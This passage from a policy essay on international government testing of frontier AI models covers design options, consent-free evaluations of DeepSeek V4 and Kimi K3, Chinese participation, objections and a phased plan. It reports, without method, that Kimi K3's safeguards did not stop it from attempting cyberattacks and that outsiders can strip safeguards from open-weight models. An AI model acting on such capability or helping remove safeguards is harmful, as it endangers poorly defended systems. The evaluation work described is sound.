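| Competent staff | Mostly at the lead | At every qualified institute | A few from each country | A large permanent staff |
| Limit on delay | 15 working days in the example | About 10 | About 10, plus time for vetting | Whatever the treaty allows |
| Response to a bad result | Each government decides | Each government decides | The members must agree who hears first | The treaty could set a common rule |

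The lead institute is probably the best place to start, because it requires the least from developers and could use existing relationships. A pooled team would be more convincing to countries that don't trust the lead institute. Only the treaty body could make inspection compulsory across borders, but the governments with the most to lose from compulsory inspection would have to agree to it.

### Testing without consent

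All four designs work better if the developer cooperates, but evaluators can still learn a good deal about a model without the developer's agreement, especially if its weights are public.

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers, using the settings its Chinese developer recommends. The centre repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check its own setup for faults, and got the same result. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months.

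The difference came from the choice of tests. V4 scored 44% on a private software task and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but the two were much closer on several published science and mathematics tests. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. DeepSeek also couldn't have trained its model on the private task. But nobody else can repeat a private test, which is a good reason for institutes in other countries to run their own.

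The joint American and British test of Kimi K3 in July was even quicker. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so the institutes must have tested K3 before they could download its weights. They ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted, and did not say whether Moonshot had helped.

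K3 never took full control of its target in 41 exercises based on real browser flaws, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On a simulated company network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems if someone gave it a way in.

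That finding was available four days before the weights were due to be published, when it was most useful. UK AISI warns that once weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, watch for misuse or repair its safeguards for everyone. But neither institute had any power to delay Moonshot, and if the company had published the weights on the first day, the institutes could only have used the test to warn defenders.

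Open models also suit institutes with little money. UK AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. An institute like Kenya's could practise on open models and compare its results with Britain's without anyone's permission.

Testing without consent reaches less far when the weights are secret.

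| Developer | What outsiders can do without its consent | What could persuade or compel it to do more |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes its weights | Test the model fully once it is public, and remove its safeguards | A short test before the weights come out |
| Sells access to a closed model | Ask questions as a customer, while refusals hide some abilities and the company can close the account | The EU's AI Act, public contracts, or Belfield's limits on access to chips |
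| Uses a model only inside the company | Nothing useful | A national law or a treaty |

Some companies fit more than one row, since a company may publish a small model and keep its strongest one secret. Even with an open model, outsiders can't see earlier checkpoints or company records, or ask staff how they trained it.

### Bringing in Chinese developers

CAISI now routinely tests open Chinese models, though this does not mean the Chinese companies are participating. It had already assessed an earlier Kimi model and several from DeepSeek, and it kept publishing about Chinese models in July 2026, after the administration reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports on leading models.

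One of them, Z.ai, has shown how participation might begin. It released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while it ran a safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks, or ten working days, is enough time for the lead test in the earlier example but not for the shared review. If Z.ai had waited one more week and admitted a foreign institute, several governments could have learned about the model before publication of the weights made its release irreversible.

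A Chinese company has reasons to hesitate before giving CAISI early access to its models. The American government tests Chinese models as part of its competition with China. According to NIST, the government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of these models and to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. A company that gave CAISI early access could expect an unflattering report, and perhaps trouble at home. It might be easier for the company to accept Singapore's institute as a lead, because that institute has no comparable instruction.

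China would also want something in return, and the United States is unlikely to offer early access to its own models when it hesitated to give this to Britain. An exchange covering only released models would be more realistic, but even that can be difficult between companies in the same country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models.

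Alternatively, each country's institute could test its developers' models and share a report with the other country. Foreign institutes could check a Chinese report on an open model within days of its publication. China could not check an American report on a closed model this way, so it would need more evidence, such as transcripts or a few private tasks of its own.

In September the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes texts from both sides, but the quoted passages do not mention testing. In November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced the dialogue's launch (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system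 for AI safety*, name mistrust and competition as obstacles, but experts they cite see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. An incident channel could lead to joint testing if engineers on both sides used it to explain how a failure had happened and how others could test for it.

### The main objections

The risk of a leak grows with the number of evaluators. If each of five institutes has a 1% chance of leaking something, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. If only a lead institute has access to the model, the chance that the model leaks stays near 1%. A pooled team could test the model on the developer's premises. The test report could still leak, so the partners should get scores and a description of any serious flaw, but not a working attack. Requiring testers to wait before joining one of the developer's competitors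 would limit the spread of know-how but make recruitment harder.

Concerns about political control are harder to answer. The American centre's mission includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring US "dominance" of international standards, according to CAISSI. A partner could fairly ask whether the centre would report a damaging finding about an American model. A Chinese or European lead would face the same suspicion. Rotating the lead would help, as would letting partners send private test tasks and publish their disagreements. For open models, the best protection is for a second institute to repeat the test. None of these measures would force a government to allow a test it wanted to prevent.

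A large group of countries might agree only on standards that its least willing member could accept. Developers might also write their own standards before the countries agree on any. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the American regulator of brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies' standard could become the most that any country asks for. An international agreement should therefore set a minimum and let any member ask for more. The EU could then keep its code of practice, and a country particularly worried about biological weapons could add tests for them. Developers would dislike the extra work, but much less than a separate full test in each country.

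Finally, a company could advertise that five governments had tested Heron, and customers could conclude that it was safe. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become "a checkbox exercise", and an international label would make a weak test look more impressive. The institutes could refuse to give a pass or fail. Their report would instead describe what Heron did, how much access they had, which version they tested and when the result expires. The contract could forbid the developer to call the test an approval. Journalists and customers might still treat it as one, but the institutes could correct them publicly.

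### A plausible order of steps

Governments need not choose one design for good. They could begin with the least demanding and add others as testers gained experience:

1. Institutes run the same tests on released open models and publish their settings and scores. This requires staff and a modest budget, but no permission, so it could begin at once.
2. The developers' home governments publish rules on which foreign evaluators may test which models, and promise notice of any change. For most frontier models this requires a decision in Washington. Without it, foreign institutes would remain limited mostly to models that are already public.
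3. One volunteer developer accepts a lead test with a shared review. This requires a contract that lets the lead pass its findings to named partners, a fixed limit such as 15 working days, and a plan for what happens if the result is bad.
4. A small pooled team works at a developer's site, and later through secure remote access. This requires vetting that covers every tester's nationality, someone to pay for travel and model use, and software that can handle a large model without slowing the test too much.
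5. Institutes recognise each other's results for one narrow kind of test, probably hacking. This requires matching scores on several models, regular checks of each institute, and a quick way to suspend one that makes serious mistakes.
6. Governments set up an international body, which starts with an incident registry and containment standards and takes on inspections later. The registry requires companies to report their failures honestly. Inspections require a treaty that covers the United States and China, national laws that let inspectors in, and a way to respond when a government refuses.
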